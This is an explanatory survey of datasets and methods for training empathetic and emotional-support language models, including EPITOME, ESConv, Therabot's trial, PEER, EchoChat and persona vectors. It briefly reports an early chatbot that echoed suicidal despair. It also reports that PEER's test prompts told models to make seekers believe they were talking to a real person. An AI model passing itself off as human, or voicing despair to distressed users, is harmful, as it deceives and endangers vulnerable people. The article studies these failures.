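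However, the listeners did more than offer stock sympathy. An expert annotator working with Welivita and Pu labelled the purpose of 521 listener sentences from conversations about eight emotions. Of these, 24.4% were questions, 22.5% were acknowledgements such as "that sounds like double good news", 9.6% expressed agreement and 5.4% expressed sympathy. In their first reply to a sad or angry speaker, listeners were much more likely to ask a question than to express a similar or opposite emotion. The dataset therefore contains a fair amount of cognitive empathy, though the questions are often as simple as "what happened?"

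Debnath and Conlan also question the emotion words, pointing out that "prepared" is hardly an emotion and that nobody checked whether people could tell "angry" from "furious" in the written situations. In about 5% of cases the opening line contained the emotion word itself, so the listener knew which emotion to respond to. Their more serious criticism is that raters judged selected replies without talking to the model, so the scores do not measure whether it would stay empathetic through a longer conversation.

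Some newer projects have a language model write the listener's side. *ER-EDF* (2026), on spoken dialogue, generates one reply that emphasises emotional support and another with more proportionate empathy, because its researchers worried that the first kind would become formulaic.

### Emotional reactions, interpretations and explorations

Debnath and Conlan also argue that no method exists for checking whether an exchange is empathetic. That goes too far, because Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, had already proposed one. Working with clinical psychologists, they adapted scales for face-to-face therapy to written peer support, where one person posts about a problem and a stranger answers. Their scheme, EPITOME, gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three components. These are their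 examples of replies to someone about to have an anxiety attack:

| Component | Weak (1 point) | Strong (2 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction: expressing warmth or concern | "Everything will be fine." | "I feel really sad for you." |
| Interpretation: conveying an understanding of the person's feelings | "I understand how you feel." | "This must be terrifying." |
| Exploration: asking about feelings or experiences the post left out | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

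The first component is emotional empathy, and the other two are cognitive empathy. A reply that only gives advice, such as "Try talking to friends", scores zero on all three, although emotional support datasets include suggestions as a strategy supporters can use.

The team trained eight crowdworkers by phone and gave them feedback on 50 to 100 practice posts each. The workers then scored 10,143 pairs of posts and replies from Reddit and from TalkLife, a peer-support network. Their agreement was high for a judgement about empathy, with an average kappa of 0.69. Kumar and colleagues' experts, who scored a sample of the Reddit pairs, agreed well on explorations (median weighted kappa 0.76) but poorly on interpretations (0.29), probably because a question is easy to spot, whereas deciding whether a reply conveys understanding takes judgement.

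Some of the scoring rules are also open to dispute. Replying that you have anxiety attacks too counts as a strong interpretation, but Kumar and colleagues' scheme treats turning the conversation to yourself as a fault. Sharma and colleagues had three people rewrite replies using suggestions based on the scores, to show how feedback might help supporters. In one rewrite, a blunt recommendation to try meditation was replaced with sympathy, a personal story and "Have you considered trying meditation?" The paper presents that sentence as an exploration, though it repeats the original advice in the form of a question.

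Sharma and colleagues trained a classifier on these scores and ran it on 235,000 TalkLife exchanges about mental health. Replies averaged 1.09 points out of 6. Supporters did not improve with practice, and their emotional reactions weakened by 36% over three years. A model trained on unfiltered peer support would therefore learn from mostly unempathetic replies, at least by this measure.

Choosing training examples by their likes could bias the data by removing questions that keep people talking. Replies with strong explorations received 44% fewer likes than replies with none, but 47% more answers, although this is only a correlation.

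### Empathetic text and toxic output

A scheme that separates the kinds of empathy also lets researchers select training text by kind. Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2022) did this in *Mitigating Toxic Degeneration with Empathetic Data* to make a model less likely to write insults, threats and other abuse. They expected cognitive empathy to help more than emotional empathy, arguing that sharing the feelings of one side in a conflict can amplify hostility towards the other. For example, someone who shares the furious patient's anger may end up hating the doctor.

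They started with about 1.4 million online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and split them into 2.3 million lines. They trained a classifier on Sharma and colleagues' Reddit data, scored every line for the three components, and picked lines that scored high on only one of them. This gave them sets of 7,500 to 30,000 lines for each component, along with random samples of the same sizes.

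Each set served to fine-tune a small "expert" model in a system called DExperts, which steers another model as it writes. The probabilities for the next word are

P = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

Here z is the main model's scores for every possible next word, z⁺ is the expert's scores, and z⁻ is the scores from an "anti-expert" trained on toxic text. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, and α, which the researchers set to 2, controls how strongly the two smaller models influence the result. A word becomes more likely when the expert gives it a high score and the anti-expert gives it a low one.

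The system continued each of 10,000 prompts 25 times, and an automatic service called Perspective scored the continuations for toxicity. The table gives the chance that at least one of the 25 scored 0.5 or higher, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Expert's training text | 7,500 lines | 15,000 | 22,500 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explorations | 9.9% | 10.8% | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Interpretations | 14.9% | 14.8% | 14.2% | 16.0% |
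| Emotional reactions | 17.3% | 17.9% | 16.4% | 17.3% |
| Random non-toxic lines | 16.8% | 17.7% | 15.9% | 15.6% |

An expert trained on all 2.3 million lines gave 13.3%, and experts trained on explorations did better with a tiny fraction of the data. Lahnala and colleagues write in their abstract that the cognitive components beat the full dataset in almost all experiments, but interpretations never did on this measure. Emotional reactions did slightly worse than random lines at every dataset size.

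The advantage of explorations appears real. Two people compared 100 pairs of continuations from the best explorations model and a model trained on random lines, and they judged the explorations model's continuations less toxic and more fluent. These were also shorter than the full-data system's, but less toxic at nearly every length.

It is less clear that empathy caused the improvement. The strong explorations in Sharma and colleagues' examples are questions, and a model that tends to produce questions may simply have fewer chances to produce abuse. In one example, the prompt quotes a neighbour talking about what happens if a certain man sees a woman in a burka. The explorations model continued it with a question about what he would do, while the model trained on random lines had him calling the police. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training an expert on unempathetic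 questions, such as requests for directions.

The case against emotional empathy is even weaker. Strong emotional reactions were rare in the Reddit data, so the classifier had few to learn from, and it scored each line without the message it answered. The prompts also did not ask the model to support someone in a quarrel, where taking sides would matter. For attacks on people's identity, the kind of toxicity closest to hostility towards outsiders, all three kinds of empathetic text did better than both random lines and the full dataset.

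### Empathetic toxicity

The EmplifAI team dealt with side-taking more directly, by having people read the dialogues. Crowdworkers had written the supporters' lines, and two research assistants with at least three years' experience of medical annotation checked them for what the team calls "empathetic toxicity". The assistants considered whether each reply suited the emotion, calmed harmful feelings and offered some security. They edited or flagged replies that fell short, and the lead researcher decided whether to delete the flagged ones. The finished dataset has 4,125 dialogues.

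The paper gives three faulty answers to the patient who says the doctor does not care. One supporter says they totally understand, but then tells the patient to punch the doctor. Another agrees that all doctors are like this and asks what anyone can do, which leaves the patient with the same complaint and less hope. The third gently imagines how "sad and lonely" the patient must feel, but the patient is angry and has not mentioned being lonely.

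A filter based on EPITOME scores might keep some of these replies. "I totally understand" meets the definition of a weak interpretation. Naming sadness and loneliness seems to count as a strong one, because a reply scores higher for specifying an inferred feeling, and the published definition does not require the inference to be right. Sharma and colleagues give no credit to abusive replies, but the supporter who recommends punching the doctor is not abusing the patient, so a reviewer would have to consider what might happen next to catch that answer.

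There is little evidence yet on whether this review changes what a model learns. Fine-tuning on EmplifAI raised one Japanese model's harmlessness score from 1.01 to 3.31 out of 5, as judged by Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Much of that increase may reflect formatting, because the researchers automatically gave the lowest score to any output that was not in the required two-turn format. Another model's score rose from 2.3 to 2.6. Both models learned from the reviewed dialogues, and without a version fine-tuned on the unreviewed ones, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the review from that of the dialogues themselves.

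The evaluation also revealed a kind of harm not covered by the reviewers' three examples. Gemini gave OpenAI's o3-pro perfect scores for general empathy and harmlessness, while human raters gave it 4.03 and 4.21. She and colleagues found that the replies with the largest disagreements were polite and constructive. In one, o3-pro pointed out the patient's mistake and said it was not too late to correct it. The advice was sound, but the researchers concluded that it could put more pressure on someone who first wanted the model to acknowledge how hard things were.

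## Emotional support and counselling records

The patient might have welcomed o3-pro's advice a few turns later. Emotional support means helping someone through a problem over a conversation. A supporter has to show empathy and also judge when to ask questions, comfort or advise. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, count a conversation as effective if the person is less distressed at the end than at the start.

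### Stages and strategies in ESConv

Liu and colleagues built ESConv, the first dataset made for this task. They adapted the psychologist Clara Hill's theory of helping skills, dividing support into exploration (finding out what the problem is), comforting and action. The order is flexible. Supporters use seven named strategies, plus a category for everything else:

| Strategy | Share of supporters' messages | Example |
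|---|---|---|
| Question | 20.9% | "Can you talk more about your feelings at that time?" |
| Restatement or paraphrasing | 5.9% | "It sounds that you feel like everyone is ignoring you." |
| Reflection of feelings | 7.8% | "I understand how anxious you are." |
| Self-disclosure | 9.4% | "I feel the same way!" |
| Affirmation and reassurance | 16.1% | "You've done your best and I believe you will get it!" |
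| Providing suggestions | 15.6% | "Could you try to take a few deep breaths?" |
| Information | 6.1% | Research on sleep and exam results |
| Others | 18.1% | "I am glad to help you!" |

A conversation reproduced in *PEER* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows several of these strategies in use. Someone writes that they feel down, and when the supporter asks why, they say they are spending the holidays alone. The supporter reflects how tough that must be, and the person adds that they can't stop thinking about how lonely they are. The supporter suggests a video call with friends, but the person has already tried that and the friends can't work the software. A film didn't help either. The supporter then recommends online games, and this suggestion works because the person enjoys strategy games.

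The first suggestion failed because the supporter hadn't asked what the person had already tried. The mistake set this conversation back only a turn or two, but Liu and colleagues warn that telling someone to go for a walk before understanding the problem can be offensive or even harmful. The student who failed an exam might take early advice about resits as a sign that nobody wants to hear about the family. Waiting too long to make suggestions can also be a problem, because comfort with no prompt to change anything may not improve how the person feels.

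To collect ESConv, the researchers paired crowdworkers as seekers and supporters. Seekers discussed their own problems, and 75.2% of the conversations concerned a current problem. Applicants for the supporter role took a tutorial on the stages and strategies of emotional support, and only 425 of 5,449 passed. Supporters chose a strategy before writing each message, and these choices became the dataset's strategy labels.

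Liu and colleagues kept 1,053 of 2,472 conversations. They removed unfinished and short ones, then applied further criteria, including that the seeker's distress had to fall by at least one point on a scale from 1 to 5. Average distress fell from 4.04 to 2.14, and they take this to show that the supporters were effective. But they had selected for conversations in which the seeker felt better, so the fall partly reflects the selection. They also rechecked 130 conversations that had missed only the distress criterion, concluded that most of these seekers had misread the scale, and revised and kept 92% of the conversations. The fall in distress is therefore a poor measure of how much the supporters helped, although this may be a sensible way to choose examples for a model to imitate.

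Their test of timing is more informative. They fine-tuned BlenderBot, a small chatbot, to choose a strategy before writing each reply, and compared it with a version that chose strategies at random in the same overall proportions as the human supporters. In 100 comparisons, people preferred the trained chooser 56 times and the random one 36 times. They preferred it 48 to 27 for helpful suggestions and 47 to 39 for comfort, though the comfort result is compatible with no difference. Timing may therefore matter more for advice than for comfort, but the result for suggestions met only a loose standard of statistical significance (p < 0.1).

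ESConv leaves out some of what counsellors do. Hill's second stage is insight, in which the helper leads people to see their own behaviour differently. Liu and colleagues replaced it with comforting because they considered insight too risky for untrained supporters. For similar reasons they omitted "challenging", or pointing out irrational beliefs. They kept affirmation, which *TransESC* (2023) defines as including affirming the seeker's ideas. A model trained on ESConv probably learns from many more examples of agreeing with people than of questioning their beliefs. The review *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026) also finds that the dataset doesn't cover real-world scenarios or the full range of counselling strategies.

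### Three training sets for Therabot

Therabot is a therapy chatbot that the psychologist Nicholas Jacobson and the psychiatrist Michael Heinz began building at Dartmouth College in 2019. In an interview on Depresh Mode's *Ep. 209 Nicholas Jacobson* (2025), Jacobson described how the chatbot's behaviour changed as the team replaced its training data.

The team started with conversations from online peer-support forums and had some reason for optimism, because earlier research had linked such forums to better mental health among cancer survivors. But when they told the model they were depressed and asked what to do, it replied that it felt depressed every day, had no energy to get out of bed and wanted its life to be over. Jacobson was paraphrasing the reply from memory, but The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025) gives a very similar exchange. The model was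 writing what people on a depression forum write. Hearing that others feel the same may comfort someone on a forum, but such a reply is alarming from a chatbot meant to help.

Next, the team used transcripts of videos made to train psychotherapists. The model now answered "Mm-hm" and "Go on". Within three to five turns, it usually attributed users' problems to their relationship with their mother, even though no one had mentioned her. The team judged about 1 in 10 of its replies both personalised and acceptable. The therapists in the videos may well have been good at their jobs, but the transcripts left out the nods and tone of voice that accompany "mm-hm" in person.

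The team then wrote its own conversations. Experts invented patients and wrote what an ideal Therabot would say to them, drawing on treatments that had worked in clinical trials. A second expert reviewed each dialogue before it entered the training data. By 2025, more than 100 people had spent over 100,000 hours on this work. Jacobson says that about six months before ChatGPT's release, 9 in 10 of Therabot's replies were personalised and evidence-based.

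These proportions come from the developers' own ratings. Language models also improved between 2019 and 2022, so better data may not explain the whole increase. The kinds of failure are stronger evidence that the data mattered, because each reproduced a recognisable habit of the people the model had learned from.

The team behind Therabot has given conflicting accounts of how it trained the model. Heinz told Valley News (2026) that the team had trained its own model from scratch. The report of their clinical trial describes a model fine-tuned on expert-curated dialogues, and Jacobson described the method as "expert supervised fine-tuning" in an interview with Crisis Now. Fine-tuning seems more likely for the version in the trial. If so, the expert dialogues only partly shape Therabot's replies.

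Unlike ESConv, Therabot's design includes a way of challenging users' distorted beliefs. Jacobson says the team wants it to ask questions that lead users to test their own thoughts, instead of telling them they are wrong. This is a standard technique in cognitive therapy, and he contrasts it with the near-constant validation he sees in general-purpose chatbots.

### The 2025 trial

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) covers 210 adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had clinically significant depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted the Therabot group to use it every day for four weeks, and they could then use it as they liked for another four. Participants sent an average of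 260 messages.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports reductions of 51% in depression symptoms, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns about body image and weight. These figures compare Therabot users with their own starting point, and people on the waiting list improved too. The Mental Elf's independent review, *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, reports that after eight weeks depression scores fell by 7.93 points with Therabot and 4.22 on the waiting list. More than half of the improvement in depression might therefore have happened without the chatbot.

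The remaining difference of 3.71 points is substantial. Therabot users' average improvement exceeded the five points that count as clinically meaningful for one person, while the waiting-list group's did not. After eight weeks, Therabot users were also ahead by 0.79 standard deviations on anxiety and 0.63 on weight concerns.

The trial tested Therabot under human supervision. Staff checked every reply after Therabot sent it and contacted participants when something went wrong. They intervened 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. Jacobson says he read nearly every message in near real time during the first half of the trial. The results provide little evidence of what would happen if thousands of people used the same model unsupervised.

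The Mental Elf points to other limits. Participants knew whether they had the chatbot, which could affect how they rated their own symptoms. About 27% were receiving other treatment. Most had a university degree, and as volunteers they were probably more open to AI than average.

Because the trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, it also cannot show whether the expert-written dialogues caused the improvement. Daily prompts, attention from researchers or any reasonably kind chatbot might have produced some of the benefit. To find out, researchers could compare Therabot with a general-purpose model under the same supervision. Jacobson has said he wants to compare Therabot with human therapists next. As of August 2026, it was still available only in approved studies.

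### Real, acted and machine-written conversations

Real records contain the hesitations, contradictions and changes of subject of actual distress. They also contain poor replies, and using the records raises questions of consent. Actors and expert writers can follow a plan without exposing anyone, but they may write patients who are more articulate and cooperative than real ones. ESConv falls between the two, because people were paid to discuss mostly real problems. Machine-written conversations cost far less, so datasets of them can be much larger.

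MentalChat16K is a dataset of about 16,000 questions and answers. Some come from coaches' sessions with people caring for patients in palliative or hospice care, which the developers paraphrased using a language model. GPT-3.5 generated the rest.

The Chinese dataset SoulChat contains over two million conversations. Its developers used ChatGPT to expand counselling questions and answers into longer exchanges that included listening, comfort and questions. *Are You Listening to Me?* (Knob, Rigatti and colleagues, 2025) notes that fine-tuning on SoulChat made models' replies significantly more empathetic.

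Knob and colleagues' own experiment had less encouraging results for machine-written listening dialogues. A communication expert wrote 24 short dialogues in which a listener helps a speaker identify feelings and needs. In one, the speaker is furious that someone keeps leaving dirty dishes in the sink. The listener names anger and frustration, checks whether that sounds right, and suggests that the speaker needs reciprocity and respect. The researchers asked ChatGPT and Gemini to extend each dialogue from five turns to twelve.

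The continued conversations generally became more positive, as the expert's had, according to VADER, a program that scores text from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive) based on its words. The expert gave both sets of continuations 5 out of 5 for being friendly, nice and sensible, but 1 out of 5 for empathic listening, and found the machine-written listeners judgemental and uninterested in exploring feelings and needs. In the dishes conversation, Gemini's listener suggested a therapist or clearer boundaries, while ChatGPT's ended with a general remark about the importance of feeling heard.

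The low scores are weak evidence about either model because they come from one expert who knew that a machine had written the text, and whose definition of empathic listening left little room for advice. The researchers only prompted the models, though they describe them as fine-tuned. The expert also gave a 1 to two comparison sets of ordinary chat, in which people talked about things like a good book or a dog that had stopped chewing shoes, and so expressed little distress for a listener to explore.

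The experiment shows why rising sentiment is a poor measure of support. Speakers in the ordinary chats also became more positive, and in the continued dialogues the same model wrote the lines of both the listener and the person who appeared to feel better. A developer who selected training conversations because they ended happily could easily collect many in which the listener did nothing useful.

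### PEER

Wang, Liu and colleagues tried to teach a model the decisions behind a supportive reply. They pooled ESConv, SoulChat and several other collections, then used a language model to remove incoherent or obviously artificial dialogues, more than 23% of the data. In one discarded example, a seeker's entire turn was the stage direction "(describing the quarrel)".

PEER, the resulting model, writes three steps before it replies:

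1. It summarises the person's problem and decides whether the conversation is at the exploration, comforting or action stage.
2. It infers the person's emotion and its intensity from the text and, where available, a photograph of their face.
3. It chooses a support strategy.

To create training data, GPT-4o wrote the steps and a reply for 5,467 dialogues. Human annotators marked each step true or false and compared GPT-4o's reply with the original one. One dialogue was the conversation about the lonely holidays. By the end, the person had thanked the supporter and was leaving to look for games. GPT-4o's analysis recommended further exploration, and its reply asked about the main challenges in staying connected. The annotators marked all three steps false and preferred the original reply, which wished the person a pleasant day.

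The researchers first fine-tuned PEER to imitate good examples, then used reinforcement learning. A reward model trained on the annotations scored each output:

r = 0.5(s₁ + s₂ + s₃) + 0.5p + f

Each s is 1 if the reward model accepts that step and 0 otherwise. The value p is 1 if the reward model judges the reply at least as good as the reference, and f is 1 if the output contains every required part. One model judges both the steps and the reply because two separate models might disagree. For example, one might approve a plan to comfort someone while the other gives the highest score to a reply full of practical advice.

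This formula rewards the steps much more than the reply, with at most 1.5 of the 3 available points for the steps and 0.5 for the reply. The best version of the reward model caught 67% of the faulty history analyses in a test set, 43% of the faulty strategy choices and only 30% of the faulty emotion judgements, so PEER can earn points for misreading someone's feelings.

Reinforcement learning also made the replies repetitive, so the researchers reduced the reward for repetition:

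r′ = r / [(1 + τa)(1 + τb)]

Here a is the output's average similarity to earlier messages in the conversation, and b is its similarity to the other outputs the model drafted at the same point. The factor τ is close to 0 for very short outputs, so a simple goodbye isn't penalized, and approaches 1 for longer ones. If τ is 1, a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, a perfect score of 3 falls to 1.67.

On SAGE, another test with a simulated user, the untuned Qwen3-VL model scored 72.47. Imitation alone reduced this to 25.96, reinforcement learning brought it back to 73.50, and the repetition penalty raised it to 85.07. SoulChat2, a counselling model from the group behind SoulChat, scored 44.38. A model trained to imitate a supportive dataset evidently does not always become more supportive, at least to a simulated user. The comparison is less circular than the one in *RLVER*, because PEER's rewards came from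 a model trained on human judgements.

The researchers also tested the models on messages that disclosed a crisis. The untuned model directed people to a professional, a hotline or someone they trusted in 9.6% of its replies, the imitation-only version in 40.4%, and the final PEER model in 30.8%. The instructions may partly explain these low rates, since they told every model to keep its replies short and to make the seeker think it was a real person.

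### Consent and anonymity

ESConv's crowdworkers agreed to take part after the researchers explained how they would use the conversations. People who post on support forums or contact a counsellor usually do so for reasons other than providing research data.

The best-known dispute over such records involves Crisis Text Line, a US charity whose volunteers counsel people by text message. In January 2022, Politico reported that the charity had shared data from its conversations with Loris, a for-profit company it had set up. Loris sold software intended to help customer service staff communicate with more empathy. Crisis Text Line replied that it had removed identifying details and had disclosed the sharing in the terms of service that texters accepted. Critics argued that someone considering suicide can't be expected to study terms of service, and that agreeing to receive help does not mean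 agreeing to improve a commercial product. Within days of the report, the charity ended the arrangement and asked Loris to delete the data.

Counselling records can identify people even without their names, which weakens the defence that the data were anonymous. Someone in distress often explains the problem through details about their job, family, illness and town. Suppose a texter says that she is a night nurse in a small town and that her twin brother died in a boating accident last spring. A program can delete her name and phone number, but her colleagues would still recognise her. Paraphrasing, as in MentalChat16K, changes the wording but may preserve the combination of facts. Deleting those facts protects people better but also removes much of what a good reply would address.

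Heinz made a similar point about Therabot's studies, telling Valley News that removing names is not enough because someone reading the conversations could probably still identify the participants. His team has never trained on those conversations, and he said doing so would require consent from every participant.

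## Selecting, filtering and rewriting emotional data

Language models can write hundreds of thousands of emotional training examples, far more than a research team can read closely. Developers therefore use automatic rules to decide which examples to keep, how much weight to give each one in training, and how to reword them.

### Model judges and empathy scales

One common filter is a model judge, a language model that scores text against a list of criteria so that a program can keep the examples that pass. *EchoChat* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) filtered the training data for a voice assistant this way. Several language models wrote things users might say, and GPT-4o checked whether each message gave an empathetic listener something to interpret, went beyond small talk, matched its emotion labels, was coherent and made sense without further context. More than 400,000 passed.

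The last criterion, that messages be self-contained, probably filters out many useful examples. Upset people often send messages like "she did it again", and a model can learn to ask what happened by seeing such messages answered with a question.

*ER-EDF* cites evidence that judges are also biased towards longer answers and text they wrote themselves. With emotional data, they could therefore prefer a long reply full of validation to a short one that suits the person better.

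Fu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ENPMR-Bench*, used a psychological scale as the criteria. They were building a Chinese test of whether a chatbot can comfort someone by recalling the right detail from earlier conversations, but the same filter would work on training data. It has two stages:

1. A GPT model checks that the dialogue is faithful to the memory it is supposed to use.
2. GPT-4o rates the dialogue on 12 statements from the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a 1962 questionnaire about how well a therapist understands a client. A program discards dialogues that average below 2.

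Six of the statements describe success ("The counselor almost always understands exactly what I mean") and six describe failure ("The counselor does not understand me"). Anyone using such a scale has to reverse the scores on the negative statements before averaging. Otherwise, if each statement is scored from 1 to 5, a perfect counsellor and a hopeless one would both average 3, because each would get six 5s and six 1s.

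All 12 statements are about understanding, so an understanding counsellor who gives dangerous advice could still pass. GPT-4o also wrote the dialogues it scored. Two people checked a random sample and gave the replies an average of 0.80 for appropriateness, where 1 means appropriate and 0 means not.

A fixed cutoff can also let too many replies through if the judge scores them too high, even if it ranks them sensibly. When Fu and colleagues later used GPT-4o to score chatbots' replies, its ratings agreed well with those of two annotators (weighted kappa of 0.77 and 0.75). But it gave DeepSeek-V3's replies an average of 4.59 for empathy, while people gave a sample of them 4.23.

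### Speech that contradicts its label

Voice data need another check, because a speech generator asked for a sad voice may produce a flat or cheerful one. In *Empathy Omni*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write questions with emotion labels and empathetic replies across 20 subject areas, and then turned the text into speech. They transcribed the clips with one program and removed those with too many wrong words. They used another program to predict the emotion in each voice and removed clips where the prediction contradicted the label.

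The filter can only be as good as the program that recognises emotions. Suppose 900 of 1,000 clips have the right emotion. Suppose also that the program is right 60% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other five emotions, at 8% each. The filter will keep 540 of the good clips and about 8 of the 100 bad ones. This reduces the share of bad clips from 10% to about 1.5%, but it also discards 360 good clips.

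An accuracy of 60% is plausible for difficult speech. *ER-EDF* fine-tuned five audio models to recognise emotion, and they scored between 43% and 66% on two collections of acted dialogue. Emotion may be easier to recognise in synthetic voices, since they tend to express the emotion they are assigned.

The lost clips are unlikely to be a random sample. A program recognises sobbing more easily than a slight tremor, so the filter tends to keep obvious emotion and discard subtle emotion. This bias is probably stronger in EchoChat's filter, which keeps only clips with consistent, high-confidence signals from two emotion recognisers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the Empathy Omni model has difficulty with subtle emotions and sometimes attends to the words more than the tone. Their filter may contribute to this, but they did not train a version of the model without it.

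### Balancing by emotion or topic

To balance a dataset, the developer needs a label for each example and a target share for each group. A simple way to reach the target is to give every example in a group the weight

w = target share / current share

If grief makes up 1% of a dataset and the target is 10%, each grief example has to be used ten times as often. If there are only 50 of them, the model trains on the same 50 replies repeatedly and may memorise them. Collecting or generating more examples avoids this but costs more.

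Wang and colleagues drew 50,000 examples, balanced across happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust, for the reward model that scores EchoChat's replies. DeepSeek then wrote replies at different quality levels, from harmful or dismissive (0) through generically sympathetic (2) to fully suitable (5). Balancing helps because a reward model trained on few angry examples may learn to always give a soothing voice a high score.

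However, balancing only works on labeled categories. A dataset can have equal shares of all six basic emotions and still contain very little shame. In one of the team's test cases, someone is ashamed of having put off a literature review for the fourth time that month, and the label for the voice is "contempt". Similarly, a dataset can have equal numbers of conversations about work and family, but the work conversations may all end in advice and the family ones in comfort.

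### Rewriting the tone

To change the tone of a reply, the developer gives a language model the original with an instruction to keep the content, and trains on the new version. Suppose the original reply to the student who failed an exam is:

> You can resit on 14 August. Register by 1 July, because the university does not accept late forms.

A warm version might be:

> I'm so sorry. That must have been a horrible day. The good news is that you can resit in August, and there's plenty of time to sign up.

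This has lost the exact date, the deadline and the warning about late forms, and "plenty of time" is a new claim that may be false. A model trained on thousands of such rewrites could learn to be vague and falsely reassuring whenever it is warm. Any experiment on warm rewriting therefore has to check that the content survived. A reasonable procedure is:

1. List every fact, instruction and warning in the original, and check that the rewrite contains each one.
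2. List every claim in the rewrite, and check that the original supports it. This catches added reassurance.
3. Check that both versions agree or disagree with the user to the same extent.

A model judge can make these comparisons, with people checking a sample. A single overall similarity score is a weaker test, because "you can register late" and "you can't register late" have almost the same wording but opposite meanings. Where a question has a known answer, a program can compare the answers before and after.

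*ER-EDF* replaces replies altogether, because the originals in its two collections of acted dialogue were often unsympathetic or even confrontational. A language model fine-tuned for psychological support wrote an empathy-focused reply and a natural one to each turn. Only the empathy-focused instructions asked it to validate the speaker's feelings explicitly. Nine people then listened to 77 dialogues and ranked the replies:

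| Reply | Ranked first, IEMOCAP (long two-person scenes) | Ranked first, MELD (scenes from *Friends*) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.5% | 11.0% |
| Natural | 50.9% | 37.7% |
| Empathy-focused | 41.6% | 51.3% |

The researchers suggest that explicit empathy suits quick sitcom exchanges, while longer conversations call for something less conspicuous. This is plausible but uncertain, since only 22 of the dialogues came from MELD. The result still shows a risk of filtering by empathy score. The empathy-focused replies scored higher on an automatic measure in both collections, so keeping only the higher-scoring kind would have discarded the kind people preferred in IEMOCAP.

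The researchers also tried to define excessive empathy with an index. It averages the empathy weights of a reply's words, subtracts weights for self-focused distress, and penalises repetition, excess length and more empathy than the situation seems to need. The length penalty starts at about 23 words when the speaker is angry and 18 when the speaker is neutral. The index favoured the reply people preferred in 68.5% of comparisons, but how strongly it favoured a reply had almost no correlation with human preference (0.035). The researchers used the new replies only to evaluate other models, so the experiment does not show what training on either kind of reply would do.

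### Leaving out crises

Besides applying the five criteria, Wang and colleagues removed credible threats and messages that contained or implied self-harm. There is a good case for this, because language models wrote and checked EchoChat's 400,000 replies, and no clinician could read them all. A poor reply to someone considering suicide could do far more harm than one about a noisy neighbour. Therabot's first version learned to express despair from unvetted peer-support forum data. A developer can also have a separate system detect crises and take over.

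Filtering out messages that imply self-harm may keep a model from learning how to respond to a crisis. People often mention suicidal thoughts indirectly, so the filter also removes ambiguous messages. The remaining conversations include many people in intense distress for whom comfort is enough, and a model trained on them could learn that comfort is always enough.

One of EchoChat's published examples shows why filtering out crisis messages matters. A user says "I just can't do this anymore", that "they" keep throwing curveballs, and that it feels like drowning. The model rates the distress as intense and validation as more needed than solutions, then generates an offer to listen or take a slow breath together. The message is probably about a job or something similar, and the reply suits that. But someone thinking about suicide could begin the same way, and the reply contains no question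 about what the user means. This is a single example, and the model might have generated the same reply even if the filter had kept crisis messages.

The underlying model's safety training may not fill the gap. In PEER's crisis tests, the untuned model seldom referred people to help, and later training first raised the referral rate and then lowered it.

A direct test would fine-tune three copies of one model:

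- The first would learn from data without crisis messages.
- The second would learn from the same data plus crisis messages with replies written by clinicians.
- The third would get the same number of extra clinician-written replies, but to ordinary distress, in case good replies help whatever their subject.

Clinicians who did not know which copy was which would then score conversations containing explicit crises, implied crises or ordinary sadness. If the second copy recognised more crises without treating ordinary sadness as an emergency, that would be strong evidence for including crisis conversations. If all three copies did equally well, excluding them would be safer. EchoChat's benchmark cannot test this because none of its five categories is about crises.

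### Persona vectors and projection difference

All of these filters assess the text itself rather than its effect on the model, which is what matters. A thousand replies might each look reasonable and still lean slightly towards agreeing with the user. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which can be used to estimate that effect before training.

A persona vector is a trait direction, meaning a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. To find it, a researcher collects responses that show the trait and responses that do not, for instance by instructing the model to flatter the user in one case and to be candid in the other. The researcher then averages the activations for each set at one layer of the model, subtracts one average from the other and scales the result to length 1:

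v = (m₊ − m₋) / |m₊ − m₋|

Here m₊ is the average with the trait and m₋ is the average without it. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses the same calculation. It chooses the layer by adding candidate directions to the model's activations and measuring how much the output changes while staying coherent.

The projection difference estimates how far a dataset would push the model along that direction:

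ΔP = (1/n) Σ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ′)] · v

For each of the n examples, xᵢ is the user's message, yᵢ is the reply in the training data, and yᵢ′ is the reply the model would have written without training on that data. The function a gives the average activations for a reply, and the dot product with v measures how much of the difference between the two replies' activations lies along the trait direction. Some messages lead any model to flatter the user, so the developer subtracts the activations for the model's own reply to estimate what the data would add.

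Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that the average is (4, 5) for sycophantic replies and (1, 1) for candid ones. The difference is (3, 4), its length is 5, and v is therefore (0.6, 0.8). Three invented training replies to the student might give:

| Training reply | Its activations | The model's own reply | Difference | Projection on v |
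|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declares that the exam was unfair | (5, 4) | (3, 2) | (2, 2) | 2.8 |
| Asks what happened before taking sides | (2, 3) | (4, 2.5) | (−2, 0.5) | −0.8 |
| Gives the usual answer in formal language | (6, 1) | (2, 4) | (4, −3) | 0 |

The projection for the top row is 2 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.8. The average projection over all three replies is 0.67, so this dataset would push the model towards sycophancy. Removing the reply about the unfair exam lowers the average to −0.4. The formal reply differs most from what the model would have written, but its projection is zero because the difference is unrelated to sycophancy.

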